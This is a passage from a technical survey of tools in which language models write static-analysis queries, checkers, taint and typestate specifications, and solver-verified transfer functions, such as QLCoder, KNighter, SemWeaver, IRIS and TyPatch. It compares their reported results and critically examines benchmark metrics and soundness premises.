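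In each of up to ten rounds, the model can look up CodeQL's documentation, search example queries and use a syntax tool before it submits a query. QLCoder runs the query on both versions and returns any errors and misleading paths. With Claude Sonnet 4, QLCoder succeeded for 94 of 176 vulnerabilities (53.4%) in 111 Java projects. Each query took about an hour and cost $2.90 on average. On a sample of 20 vulnerabilities, QLCoder succeeded for 55%, compared with 10% when the same model had the feedback but none of the lookup tools.

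Wang and colleagues also compared QLCoder with CodeQL's hand-written queries on 130 vulnerabilities. QLCoder's queries detected 80% of them, with an average F1 score of 0.700, while the hand-written queries detected 20%, with an average F1 of 0.073. IRIS, in which a model only identifies sources and sinks, detected 35.4%, with an F1 of 0.048.

These figures are weak evidence of how the tools would do on unknown bugs. The model was given the vulnerability and its fix when it wrote each QLCoder query, and the query was then tested on that same vulnerability. CodeQL's general suite was written without that help. The precision part of F1 also counts every path outside the patched code as a mistake, even if it leads to a different real bug. CodeQL's suite does raise many warnings. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) ran it on 167 vulnerable Java project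 versions and drew its sample of false alarms from 19,456 candidates, all from ten queries. But a fair comparison would run QLCoder's queries on projects they were not written for, and there is little evidence of that kind so far. Wang and colleagues report that one query found two previously unknown bugs in two other projects.

### Queries without a patch

*QRS* (Tsigkourakos and Patsakis, 2026) starts without a patch. A model gets a short guide to CodeQL and some examples, guesses what might be wrong with a Python package, and writes queries to test its guesses. A second agent reads the code around each result and tries to construct an attack. A third makes the final decision without the others' context, so the verdict depends on a model even though the queries are fixed once written.

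Four combinations of models, given hints about what kinds of vulnerabilities to look for, together found 19 of 20 old ones. The best single combination found 16. All four missed a flaw in the web framework FastAPI. The flaw depends on which kinds of request a browser sends without first asking the server for permission, and no particular code pattern identifies it.

Tsigkourakos and Patsakis then ran QRS in ten configurations on the 100 most-downloaded packages in PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. They count 39 vulnerabilities: 29 already known, five that received new CVE numbers, and five that maintainers acknowledged without issuing a CVE number. Two of the new vulnerabilities were in filelock, a package with 351 million downloads a month that stops programs from changing the same file at once. An attacker with access to the machine could replace a file with a link after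 filelock checked the file and before filelock used it.

CodeQL's standard Python suite detected none of QRS's 39 findings, but QRS was certain to score 39 out of 39 because the comparison counted only what it had found. At least four of the 29 known vulnerabilities also appear in the set of 20, which used package versions from just before each fix. The larger scan used later versions, such as PyYAML 6.0.3 instead of 5.3, so a tool that reports nothing there may be correct because the flaw may already be fixed. The five new vulnerabilities are better evidence that generated queries can find what the standard suite misses.

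Tsigkourakos and Patsakis also conclude that QRS detects more than 99% of vulnerabilities. They count a miss only when the final agent rejects a real finding, so they leave out vulnerabilities that no query reported. By this measure, the Gemini configuration had perfect recall on the 20 old vulnerabilities, although it missed four of them.

### Relating a loop to the size of an array

KNighter's feedback shows the model that a checker failed on one of the two versions, but often not why. *Beyond Compilation Feedback* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SemWeaver, which is designed to supply some of the missing explanation by showing the model facts that Clang has already computed, such as the control-flow graph and the memory regions that Clang passes to the checker.

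Their main example is a bug in an AMD display driver. The array `links` has $N$ elements, and the loop does roughly this:

```c
for (i = 0; i < N; ++i) {
    /* ... */
    primary   = links[i];
    secondary = links[i + 1];
}
```

The valid positions are 0 to $N-1$. On the last pass `i` is $N-1$, so the second read uses position $N$, just past the end. The patch changes the loop test to `i < N - 1`.

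KNighter's checker looked for a loop that reads `links[i + 1]` and warned unless an `if` inside the loop protected the read. The fixed code still contains the read and has no such `if`, so the checker warned about both the buggy and the fixed code. KNighter's refinement left the checker unchanged.

The missing fact connects the loop's limit to the array's capacity. In a loop with the test `i < B`, the largest value of `i` is $B-1$, so the largest position that the second read can use is

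$$(B-1)+1 = B$$

The read is safe exactly when $B < N$. With SemWeaver's evidence, the model added this condition and took $N$ from the array's declared type. The checker therefore warns about the old version, where $B = N$, but not about the fixed version, where $B = N-1$.

Yi and colleagues then wrote 114 small C programs with the same kind of loop but different names, array sizes, unrelated statements and ways of writing the limit. SemWeaver's checker warned about all 58 unsafe programs and none of the 56 safe ones. KNighter's warned about 31 unsafe programs and 31 safe ones, so its warnings were almost useless for telling the two apart. However, SemWeaver's checker was refined using these programs, so the test doesn't measure how well it performs on unfamiliar code.

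The new rule still assumes that only the loop header changes `i`. Suppose the body of the fixed loop also increased `i` by one before the second read. If `i` is $N-2$ at the start of the body, it becomes $N-1$, and the read uses position $N$ again. A rule that compares only $B$ with $N$ would raise no warning. An interval analysis would warn, because its transfer function for addition accounts for the extra increase. It also wouldn't need the patch, because it already checks that positions stay between 0 and $N-1$. Generated checkers are more useful for rules that no general analyser includes, such as the one about `devm_kzalloc`.

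### Did the analyser's facts help?

Yi and colleagues started from 39 of KNighter's checkers, none of which distinguished the code before its fix from the code after. Fifteen warned about both versions and 24 about neither. The table shows how many versions each method's checkers warned about after refinement. SemWeaver also ran without the analyser's internal facts, using only the source code, the patch and the test results.

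| Method | Vulnerable versions with a warning (of 39) | Fixed versions with a warning (of 39) | Pairs told apart | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNighter's loop | 15 | 13 | 2 | 0.448 |
| SemWeaver | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0.575 |
| SemWeaver without analyser facts | 21 | 13 | 8 | 0.575 |

SemWeaver beats KNighter's loop, but it is hard to credit the analyser's facts for the gain, because without them (last row) F1 was the same and the checkers distinguished more pairs. Much of the gain comes from trying to repair checkers that report nothing, which KNighter's loop leaves unedited.

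The facts did help with particular faults. One checker looked for a cleanup function by its name in the source code, but Clang's internal version of the program used the name `__free_kfree`. After the model added that name, the checker raised 15 warnings on the vulnerable version and none on the fixed one. Without the facts, the model missed the mismatch in its first two runs and found it in the third.

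F1 is also a poor measure here. A checker that warned about all 78 versions would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667, which is higher than that of any method in the table. The score also doesn't depend on what a warning is about. One SemWeaver checker warns about a possible allocation failure in the vulnerable version, but the patch fixed a memory leak after a failed registration.

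### Why one pair of versions is not enough

If $B$ is the set of all programs with the bug, soundness requires

$$\forall p \in B:\ C(p) > 0$$

whereas the old version of the patched code tests one member of $B$. The fixed version adds nothing to the evidence for soundness, because it only tests for a false alarm.

A checker that distinguishes the vulnerable version of a program from the patched one can still fail other tests of quality. *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 300 tasks based on 297 published vulnerabilities in five groups of programming languages. Each agent had 50 minutes to write a checker from a patch. On average over 21 combinations of model and agent software, 73.65% of attempts distinguished the two versions, but only 32.30% passed the whole evaluation, which also scans the project for false alarms, rejects checkers that hard-code the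 example, and uses Claude Opus 5 to judge whether the checker captures the cause of the bug. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenCode, passed 45.33%. The benchmark includes only tasks that a model could solve within three attempts with some human guidance, so a random set of vulnerabilities would probably be harder.

When generated checkers fail, it is mostly by missing bugs. In *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks*, Fakorede, Siddique and colleagues (2026) asked four models to recreate 113 checks from Google's Android tools. The models had only a description of each rule, not the original tests. After several rounds of error messages, the best result was 85%. Of the checks that compiled but failed their tests, 87% missed something they should have reported. Extra documentation helped the models write code that compiled, but it didn't correct the logic that decides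 when to warn. A check that passes its tests isn't necessarily sound, because the checks have only 2.6 test methods on average.

Human authors leave similar gaps. This code frees the same memory twice if `a` and `b` are both true:

```c
if (a) free(p);
if (b) free(p);
```

CodeQL's official query for double frees connected two calls to `free` only if they were in the same branch, so it raised no warning when they were in different branches. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *ARQ*, found this flaw by having a model write small test programs, running them with a memory-error detector and comparing the results with the query's. The model then broadened the query to cover any two calls to `free` in one function. ARQ accepts an edit only if the new query gives the right answer on every stored test program, but the edit can still make results worse on other programs. In one benchmark, the 12 queries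 that GPT-5.4 refined made 4,946 correct detections, down from 5,110 for the originals.

### Edits that remove the true warning

Refinement usually adds exceptions to a checker, and an exception that removes false alarms can also suppress warnings about real bugs. Yi and colleagues call this *over-pruning*. For example, someone could start with a checker that warns about every array write, then exempt any write that follows a comparison, and end up with the pattern rule that misses the bug in `put`.

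KNighter and SemWeaver both reject an edit if the checker stops detecting the bug in the original patch. This test covers only that bug, so an edit can still stop the checker from detecting others of the same kind. In one of SemWeaver's results, an edit reduced a checker's warnings from 27 to 2 on both the vulnerable and the patched version. The edit passed because the checker still warned about the vulnerable version, but neither remaining warning was about the bug that the patch had fixed.

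In KNighter, a model also decides which warnings are false alarms. If it wrongly dismisses a real bug, the next edit may stop the checker from flagging similar code throughout the kernel. The model dismissed none of the seven real bugs in the sample of 79 warnings, but by the calculation used earlier for planted bugs, it could still be dismissing up to about 35% of real bugs.

Small changes in the code can also make a checker miss a bug. Yi and colleagues replaced conditions in three patched files with equivalent ones. One of SemWeaver's checkers then went from two warnings to none on the vulnerable version, although the bug was still there. Another raised an extra warning on each version.

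### What a fixed checker offers

Even without a guarantee, running a generated checker is more practical than asking a model to read the code. Linux contains more than 7,000 calls to `devm_kzalloc` in about 5,400 files, and a model would have to examine them again for every new release. KNighter's checker needs only processor time, so developers can run it on each proposed change and catch the same mistake if it returns.

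The results are also easier to interpret than those of repeated language-model scans. If a warning disappears while the checker, the analyser and its settings stay the same, the code has changed.

Reviewers can also read the checker. KNighter's valid checkers average 126 lines, and a person who knows Clang can look for forms of null check that a checker doesn't recognise. One condition caused the gap in CodeQL's query, and a maintainer can correct it for everyone who uses the query. When a model's scan overlooks a bug, a maintainer has no comparable line to change.

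Old fixes are useful for writing checkers because programmers repeat mistakes. One Linux patch moved a call that frees a network device to the end of a function, because the function was still using the device's data. The checker KNighter wrote from that patch found the same error in another network chip's driver (CVE-2025-21715). Wu and colleagues found 13 vulnerabilities in different Python projects that all passed outside data to a system command without making it safe. They also cite an earlier study that searched Linux with 135 rules for recurring mistakes and flagged 22,568 places. Reviewers examined 400 by hand and confirmed 246 vulnerabilities.

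## Rules written by a model and run by a fixed analyser

Part of a KNighter checker expresses the rule, for example that a driver must test the result of `devm_kzalloc` before using it. The rest follows pointers from one variable to another and records which branch the program took, and is much the same for every rule. Wang and colleagues, who built TyPatch, examined 20 checkers that two models wrote in KNighter for one patch to a sensor driver. All 20 plans identified the missing null check and all 20 checkers compiled, but only two distinguished the buggy version from the fixed one. One of the failed checkers stored its record of a pointer under one key and looked it up under another, so it raised no warning on either version.

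In another approach, the model writes only the rule, as a specification in a fixed format such as a list of functions or a small table of states, and an existing engine does the rest. Every rule uses the same engine, so people can test and repair the engine once.

### Taint specifications

Taint analysis follows data that an attacker may control. In a graph whose nodes are expressions and whose edges show where data flows, the engine reports a path $v_1, \dots, v_k$ if

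$$v_1 \in \mathit{Sources},\qquad v_k \in \mathit{Sinks},\qquad v_i \notin \mathit{Sanitisers}\ \text{for every } i$$

The engine can find the paths, but someone has to specify which functions belong in the three sets. *IRIS* (Li, Dutta and Naik, 2024) gives part of this job to a language model. An entry in its format specifies a kind of node, a function and a role. For example, one entry marks the first argument of Java's `Runtime.exec`, which runs an operating-system command, as a sink.

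1. CodeQL lists the library functions that a Java project calls, along with the project's own public functions that other software might call.
2. For one class of vulnerability at a time, a model labels library functions as sources, sinks or neither. It also picks out parameters of the project's own functions that could bring in malicious data.
3. A template puts the labels into a CodeQL query, and CodeQL searches for paths.
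4. A model reads the code around each path and dismisses the paths it considers harmless.

A vulnerability in cron-utils, a Java library that parses schedules, shows what the labels add. If a schedule is invalid, the library puts the schedule's text into an error message and passes the message to `buildConstraintViolationWithTemplate`, which evaluates any expressions it contains. An attacker can therefore run a command on the server by putting an expression in an invalid schedule. CodeQL had hand-written specifications for more than 360 library modules, but they didn't list this function as a sink, so CodeQL missed the vulnerability. After GPT-4 labelled the function as a sink, CodeQL found the path from the schedule to the function.

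With GPT-4, IRIS found 55 of 120 known vulnerabilities, while CodeQL's own queries and lists found 27. IRIS found 36 when only GPT-4's sinks were replaced with CodeQL's, and 24 when only GPT-4's sources were replaced.

Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025) noticed in *QLPro* that the label a model gives a function depends on which other functions are in the same prompt. QLPro therefore has the model label each function three times, each time in a different group, and takes the majority label. If each label were independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority would be wrong 2.8% of the time. As with repeated scans, voting helps much less with mistakes the model makes every time.

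In QLPro, unlike in IRIS, the model also decides which sources and sinks to pair and writes a separate CodeQL query for each pair. In ten Java projects with 62 known vulnerabilities, QLPro found 41 and CodeQL's standard rules found 24. QLPro also found six new vulnerabilities, two of which developers had confirmed. But 175 of its 1,924 queries never compiled, so QLPro didn't check those pairs.

An independent comparison is less flattering to this approach. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, ran IRIS and two general coding agents on 105 known Java vulnerabilities in the four classes that IRIS covers:

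| Tool | Vulnerabilities found (of 105) | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 17 | 211 |
| IRIS with GPT-4 | 43 | 801 |
| IRIS with GPT-5.4 | 33 | 443 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 60 | 117 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 82 | 275 |

The agents found more vulnerabilities with fewer warnings than IRIS did with GPT-4. On current versions of 12 Java projects, about 98% of the sampled IRIS warnings were false. An agent is probably the better choice for someone who only wants to find bugs. If a written specification has an advantage, it must be in what people can conclude when the engine reports nothing.

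IRIS as published loses much of that advantage in its last step, where a model dismisses the CodeQL paths it judges harmless. In cron-utils, it dismissed five of the eight paths reported. A clean result may therefore mean only that the model dismissed every path. To avoid relying on that judgement, people would have to read all the paths, and a few hundred specifications can produce thousands.

### Typestate rules

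Some rules concern the order of operations on an object. For example, a program must not use memory after freeing it, or use a pointer before checking that it isn't null. A *typestate* rule gives each object a state and specifies how operations change that state.

TyPatch has a model write such rules from Linux patches. Each rule has seven parts:

$$R = \langle O, E, Q, q_0, \delta, q_b, K \rangle$$

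$O$ specifies which object to track, $E$ is the set of relevant events, and $Q$ is the set of states. The object starts in $q_0$, the function $\delta : Q \times E \to Q$ gives the next state, and $q_b$ is the violation state. $K$ lists the evidence needed for a report, for example that two events concern the same object.

The patch to the sensor driver, shortened here, adds a null check:

```diff
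 hwmon->sensors = devm_kzalloc(...);
+if (!hwmon->sensors)
+    return -ENOMEM;
 sensor = hwmon->sensors;
 sensor->type = hwmon_temp;
```

The rule tracks the value that `devm_kzalloc` returns, and has four transitions:

```text
Untracked + devm_kzalloc returns   -> MaybeNull
MaybeNull + branch where non-null  -> NonNull
MaybeNull + dereference            -> Violation
NonNull   + devm_kzalloc returns   -> MaybeNull
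```

A dereference is a use of the memory that a pointer refers to, as in `sensor->type`. Any combination of state and event not on the list leaves the state unchanged. The engine applies the rule as follows:

| Operation | State before the patch | State after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| `devm_kzalloc` returns | MaybeNull | MaybeNull |
| the null check lets the program continue | (no check) | NonNull |
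| `sensor` becomes another name for the pointer | MaybeNull | NonNull |
| the program uses `sensor->type` | Violation | NonNull |

The rule doesn't mention `sensor`. The engine works out that `sensor` and `hwmon->sensors` refer to the same object, which the generated KNighter checker failed to do. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each produced this rule on the first attempt.

Before accepting a rule, TyPatch checks its format, confirms that every function the rule names appears in the patch or the surrounding source, and replays the key events to make sure they lead to the violation. The model can revise a rejected rule twice. It can also decline to write one, for example when a fix depends on numerical limits. TyPatch therefore cannot express the mistake in `put`.

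### TyPatch on Linux

Wang and colleagues gave three models the same 100 Linux patches. The models wrote 249 rules, which found 559 distinct bugs in Linux 6.16. Kernel developers have confirmed 121 of them. Of the 559 bugs, 196 were found by every model's rules and 182 by only one model's rules.

They also compared TyPatch with KNighter on 38 patches from KNighter's own collection. TyPatch used 88% to 90% fewer tokens to generate its rules, and more of its reports were real:

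| Model and system | Reports | Real | Precision | Reports per real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, TyPatch | 4,584 | 214 | 4.67% | 21 |
| GPT-5.5, KNighter | 4,804 | 15 | 0.31% | 320 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro, TyPatch | 1,735 | 158 | 9.11% | 11 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro, KNighter | 2,178 | 58 | 2.66% | 38 |

The comparison leaves out KNighter's steps for refining checkers and filtering warnings, so it understates how well the complete system does. TyPatch's real reports were also less varied. With DeepSeek, 141 of the 158 were leaks and the other 17 were null-pointer errors. KNighter's 58 covered all six kinds of bug in the test and included ten misuses of kernel functions.

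TyPatch's precision is still low enough to be a serious problem for reviewers. About 95% of its GPT-5.5 reports are false, far above the 30% or so that Coverity's users would tolerate. At ten minutes per report, the low end of what Tencent's developers spend on a warning, reading them all would take about 760 hours, or three and a half hours for each true report. A reviewer who read 20 of them at random would have a 38% chance of finding no true reports.

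TyPatch is not sound, because it raises many false alarms and can still miss bugs. Three overly broad rules produced 2,729 of the 4,584 GPT-5.5 reports. One of these rules came from a patch for a bug involving two threads, but the model had described the bug as simply freeing memory and then using it.

### When silence would be a guarantee

For a clean result to show that a program has no violations, three premises must hold:

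- **Sound engine.** The engine reports every violation of the specification it receives.
- **Complete list.** The specification includes every relevant function and describes its role correctly.
- **Visible code.** The engine sees all the code that can take part in a violation, or an accurate description of it.

Let $V_S(P)$ be the violations of specification $S$ that can occur in program $P$, and let $A_S(P)$ be the violations that the engine reports. If $S^*$ is the specification we should have written and $P_{\text{seen}}$ is what the engine sees, the argument is

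$$V_{S^*}(P) \subseteq V_{S^*}(P_{\text{seen}}) \subseteq V_S(P_{\text{seen}}) \subseteq A_S(P_{\text{seen}})$$

From left to right, the three inclusions mean that the code is visible, the list is complete and the engine is sound. If all three hold and the engine reports nothing, then $V_{S^*}(P)$ is empty. If any one fails, a violation can go unreported.

An unnecessary source or sink in a specification can only add warnings, but a missing one, or a function wrongly listed as a sanitiser, can hide a bug. IRIS avoids wrongly listed sanitisers by using a fixed set that the model can't extend.

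### Is the engine sound?

CodeQL, the engine behind IRIS and QLPro, is not sound. It doesn't analyse the bodies of most library functions, and relies instead on summaries of how each one passes taint along. Cao, Ding and Xu (2026) explain in *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* that CodeQL treats a call without a summary as passing on no taint. This keeps false alarms down but makes CodeQL miss real flows. They found that ordinary-looking edits can remove CodeQL's warning while leaving the vulnerability in place. IRIS uses its language model to identify functions that pass taint along, but doesn't use the results.

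To test CodeQL with the best possible specification, Li, Jiang and colleagues gave it every project-specific function that allocates or releases memory in a set of 50 known leaks. CodeQL then found 28 leaks instead of 3, but still missed 22. Its queries mostly assume that once a program stores a pointer in a larger structure, some other part of the code is responsible for freeing the memory, and a list of functions cannot correct that assumption. With the same information, Codex found 45 leaks instead of 34, and Claude Code found 48 instead of 40.

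TyPatch's engine doesn't meet the premise either. To keep the analysis manageable, it removes the link from the end of each loop back to the start. Consider this code:

```c
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    use(p);
    if (done(i))
        free(p);
}
```

If `done(0)` is true and `n` is at least 2, the first pass frees `p` and the second uses it. With the link removed, the engine finds a use followed by a free, which is allowed. A sound analyser would carry the freed state back to the start of the loop and repeat the analysis until nothing changed.

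Merging can also lose a violation. Suppose one branch checks a pointer, another does not, and both lead to the same dereference. The pointer is NonNull on the first branch and MaybeNull on the second, so a sound merge has to give MaybeNull. A TyPatch rule can specify how to merge particular states, and some of the engine's defaults are cautious. For example, if an object needs releasing on only one branch, the merged state still requires the release. But for pairs of states that neither the rule nor these defaults cover, the result depends on the order of the incoming branches rather than on which state is safer to keep.

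The engine must also recognise which object each event involves. After `q = flag ? p : backup`, it treats `q` as the same object as `p` only if `p` and `backup` already refer to one object. Otherwise it loses the connection between `q` and `p`, and a null `p` can reach a dereference of `q` without a warning. Analysis of each unit of code is also limited to two hours.

The engine is conservative about dropping reports. When it reaches a possible violation, it may check whether a single path could produce all the required events, and it drops the report only if it can prove that none could. This protects violations the engine has already found, but can't recover those it lost earlier.

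### Does the specification list everything?

Even a perfect engine can miss bugs that the rule doesn't cover. The rule from the sensor driver names one allocator, `devm_kzalloc`. Linux also has `devm_kcalloc`, which reserves memory for an array and also returns null on failure. A driver that calls it and uses the result unchecked can crash. The engine correctly reports no violation of the rule, because the object stays Untracked and the rule has no transition for dereferencing an Untracked object.

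TyPatch may show the model related kernel functions that it could add to a rule. But its automatic checks only confirm that the functions named in a rule appear in the source, so they catch functions the model invented but not ones it left out.

Hand-written lists have gaps too. *InspectJS* (2021) describes a database function, `findByIdAndUpdate`, that was missing from CodeQL's sinks for JavaScript, so CodeQL would have missed unsafe uses of it. GPT-4's labels in IRIS were also incomplete, covering 87% of the sinks already in CodeQL's lists.

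IRIS also never considers some kinds of source, however good the model is. For library functions, it considers only return values as sources, so it misses outside data that a function such as `read(buffer, size)` writes into its argument. It considers a project's own public function only if one of the project's unit tests calls it directly, so it never passes the model an untested function that accepts an attacker's data.

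Part of a taint specification can be proved correct. Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds (2026), in *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models*, have a model guess how data moves through a function, and then try to prove that the guess leaves nothing out. One example, written in Go, takes a logger `log` and a web request `req`, writes the request to the log, and returns an error value `ret`. The model guesses that data flows only from `req` to `log`. For that guess to be sound, three other flows must be impossible:

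$$\mathit{req} \to \mathit{ret}, \qquad \mathit{log} \to \mathit{ret}, \qquad \mathit{log} \to \mathit{req}$$

The function returns only fixed values, which rules out the two flows into `ret`. Kishor and colleagues don't count information someone could infer from which fixed value comes back. To rule out the third flow, their algorithm works out what must be true of the functions this one calls and checks those in turn. A guess that allows too many flows is still sound but may cause false alarms.

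They generated 97 of these models for six large Go codebases and proved them sound for 93% of the methods covered. The proofs assume that the program has no data races, unsafe memory operations or reflection (which lets a program inspect and change its own objects as it runs). The models must be checked again whenever the application changes.

This method verifies how taint moves but not which functions are sources or sinks. Whether a function's input comes from an attacker often depends on how people deploy the program, so the code alone may not be enough to tell. Catching a missing source or sink takes a person who knows the system, or at least a list of every entry point that someone has deliberately marked as trusted.

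### Does the engine see all the code?

TyPatch analyses the kernel after compilation, so it misses code that the chosen build settings leave out. It also works on one linked group of files at a time and follows a call only if it can determine which function the call reaches. Each rule applies either to the whole kernel or to selected modules. A model may widen a narrow selection but can't narrow it further, which avoids one way of hiding a bug. However, a selection that starts too narrow stays that way unless the model widens it.

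For CodeQL, the missing code is mostly in libraries. An engine could assume that every unknown call passes taint from all its inputs to all its outputs. This would be sound for ordinary functions but would produce many false alarms. The kind of model that Kishor and colleagues prove sound avoids some of these alarms, but the engine needs the library's code to check such a model.

### A review of 249 rules

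Small specifications are much easier to review than complete checkers. Wang and colleagues compared all 249 TyPatch rules with the patches behind them. They counted a rule as faithful if it tracked the right object and correctly identified the operations that create the danger, remove it and cause the bug. Of the 249 rules, 236 (94.8%) were faithful. The share was similar for all three models, from 92.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 96.7% for GPT-5.5.

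Of the 13 other rules, six used the wrong operation, four tracked the wrong object, and three had a wrong condition or transition. A reviewer can point to each mistake in the rule itself. Together, the 13 rules produced 340 findings but only one real bug.

Only about 8% of the findings from faithful rules were real, however. These rules produced 1,131 of the 1,132 real findings, before removing duplicates between models, but also more than 12,000 false ones. These counts exclude six rules that each raised more than 2,000 raw reports, too many to review.

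The review also gives little evidence that the specifications are complete. The researchers judged their own system's rules and compared each rule with only one patch. A rule that names only `devm_kzalloc` is faithful to the sensor patch but misses the same error after `devm_kcalloc`. Of the 236 faithful rules, 77 went beyond their patch by accepting more functions or conditions, but nobody checked whether they covered every function they should.

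## Analyser parts proposed by a model and verified by a solver

Only someone who knows the kernel can judge whether a TyPatch rule names every function it should. A transfer function is easier to judge because it describes a single operation, such as an addition or a test, whose effect is exactly defined. A solver can check the transfer function against that definition, so a language model can write it without anyone having to trust the model.

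### How a solver checks a guess

Propose-and-verify methods have a proposer and a checker. The proposer can be a language model, a random search or a person. The checker accepts only proposals it can prove correct, so a bad guess wastes time but does no other harm.

The checker is usually an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. Given a formula with unknowns, it finds values that make the formula true, proves that there are none, or stops without an answer. To check a transfer function, we use the solver to search for a counterexample, a value that the operation can produce but the function leaves out.

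Take the faulty rule from earlier that returns $[0,7]$ for the test `i < 8`, whatever the range $[a,b]$ of `i` before the test. The solver looks for integers that satisfy

$$a \le i \le b,\qquad i < 8,\qquad i < 0 \ \text{ or }\ i > 7$$

The solver finds the counterexample $a = b = i = -1$ and rejects the rule. The correct rule returns $[a, \min(b,7)]$. A counterexample would have to be below $a$ or above $\min(b,7)$, which is impossible for an integer that lies between $a$ and $b$ and is less than 8. The solver reports that no solution exists, which proves the rule for every range at once. A rule also fails the check if the solver stops without an answer.

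A solver's proof is equally valid whether it comes on the first attempt or the thousandth, whereas a checker generated from a patch might pass its two-version test on the tenth attempt by luck. The proof doesn't show that the proposed part is useful, so the search needs another way to measure precision.

The idea is older than today's language models. Amurth, a tool from 2022, searched for the most precise sound rule that a given small language could express, but the search might never finish.

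### Transfer functions for neural networks

In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, Gu, Singh and Singh have language models write transfer functions for analysing neural networks. A typical analysis checks whether an image classifier gives the same answer however each pixel changes within a small limit. Each neuron applies an *activation function* to a weighted sum of its inputs, and the analyser needs a transfer function for each kind of activation function. The ranges in these networks are bounded, which makes them easier to analyse than ordinary programs.

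Their main abstract domain, DeepPoly, keeps four bounds for each neuron. Two are constants, the lowest and highest possible values. The other two are linear formulas in the values of earlier neurons, and they preserve relationships that plain intervals lose.

The model writes its rules in ConstraintFlow, a restricted language in which a rule is little more than a formula for each bound, with different cases for different input ranges. ConstraintFlow has a checker that turns the soundness of a rule into a question for the SMT solver Z3. The search works as follows:

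1. The model gets the language's grammar, a description of the domain, two worked examples and the best failed attempt so far. It proposes several rules.
2. A parser looks for errors such as unmatched brackets or undefined names. A second model gets the error messages and tries to repair the rules.
3. Z3 tries to prove each remaining rule sound for all inputs. The search ends when it succeeds.
4. If no rule passes, a *cost function* measures how wrong each one is. The rule with the lowest cost goes into the next prompt, along with its counterexamples.

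One test case is HardSigmoid, for which Gu and colleagues knew of no sound DeepPoly rule:

$$h(x)=\begin{cases}0 & x\le -3\\ x/6+1/2 & -3<x<3\\ 1 & x\ge 3\end{cases}$$

The hard case is an input range that includes both bends, such as $[-4,4]$. In one attempt, the model Llama 4 Maverick used the line $x/8+1/2$ as both the lower and the upper bound. The line fails as an upper bound at $x=3$, where it gives 0.875 but the function equals 1, and as a lower bound at $x=-3$, where it gives 0.125 but the function equals 0.

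The cost function samples points in the range, here the integers from −4 to 4, and multiplies the error at each point by a weight that is larger where the function is steep. The largest weighted error is about $0.114 \times 0.125 = 0.014$. Two other ranges give higher values, and the highest, 0.023, becomes the cost of the rule.

Two different lines solve the problem for $[-4,4]$:

$$\frac{x+3}{7}\ \le\ h(x)\ \le\ \frac{x+4}{7}$$

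Because $h$ consists of straight pieces, we only need to check the bends and the ends of the range. At −4, −3, 3 and 4, the lower line equals $-1/7$, 0, $6/7$ and 1, $h$ equals 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the upper line equals 0, $1/7$, 1 and $8/7$.

Another candidate in the paper gets the general form of these two lines right but fails in a different case, where the range starts below −3 and ends at or below 3. Its upper bound multiplies by the lower end of the range one time too many. Z3 found the counterexample $x = 3/2$ in the range $[-4,2]$, where the function equals $3/4$ but the supposed upper bound is $-5/18$. Testing the rule only on wide ranges such as $[-4,4]$ would have missed this error.

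A proof of soundness covers the rule as written in ConstraintFlow. People must still trust the rest of the analyser and the compiler that turns the rule into an executable program.

### Does the search always succeed?

Gu and colleagues present a theorem that the search reaches a sound rule in finitely many steps. Let $L_t$ be the cost after $t$ improvements. The search accepts a new rule as an improvement only if it lowers the cost by more than a fixed amount $\lambda$:

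$$L_{t+1} < L_t - \lambda$$

The cost can't fall below zero, so there can be at most $L_0/\lambda$ improvements. With the paper's setting of $\lambda = 0.0001$ and a starting cost of 0.023, the limit is 230.

This shows that the search can't keep improving forever, but not that it ends with a sound rule. To prove that, the theorem assumes that every step finds an improvement, and a model may fail to propose one. If the actual program finds no sound rule within a set number of attempts, it returns its best unsound rule, marked as a failure, so the guarantee of soundness comes entirely from Z3's check.

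GPT-5 found a sound rule for HardSigmoid without needing counterexamples. GPT-4o needed several rounds of feedback, and Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 needed more. Without the cost function, most of Llama 4 Maverick's rules were unsound. These models are no longer current, and newer ones would probably need less help. The paper reports the best of several runs for each task, so it doesn't show how often a single run succeeds.

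### How precise are the rules?

A sound rule can still be too loose to prove anything useful. Gu and colleagues measured how many correctly classified images the analyser could certify, meaning it proved that no small change to the image would alter the answer. The changes allowed were up to 0.005 in every pixel for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and up to 0.8 in one pixel for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The table shows some results for GPT-5's rules.

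| Images and network | Activation function | Certified with generated rule | Certified with hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | ReLU | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 neurons | HardTanh | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | HardTanh | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers of 100 | ReLU6 | 44.9% | none available |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers of 100 | HardSwish | 11.5% | none available |
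| MNIST, 3 layers of 100 | HardSigmoid | 23.2% | none available |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 100 | GELU | 94.0% | none available |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 100 | ELU | 14.0% | none available |

The generated and hand-written rules agree exactly because they compute the same bounds in different notation. GPT-5 may have learned some of these rules in training. The new rules have no hand-written versions to compare with, and it is hard to tell whether low precision comes from a loose rule or from a network that small changes really can fool. The paper describes the precision as consistently high, which doesn't fit 11.5% for HardSwish or 14.0% for ELU. The prompt also helped GPT-5 with HardSwish by including a ready-made function for $x(x+3)/6$, the curved part of its graph.

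The percentages seem to be fractions of at most 100 images (23.23% is 23 out of 99, for example), although the paper mentions the full test set. The paper also reports both 100% and 29.3% for what appears to be the same HardSigmoid network, but these may be two networks trained with different settings.

### Three functions checked by hand

Z3 could not handle GELU, ELU or Sigmoid, which involve exponentials or the normal distribution. Gu and colleagues checked the rules for these functions by hand and wrote the counterexamples themselves, so the guarantee for them depends on the researchers' own mathematics.

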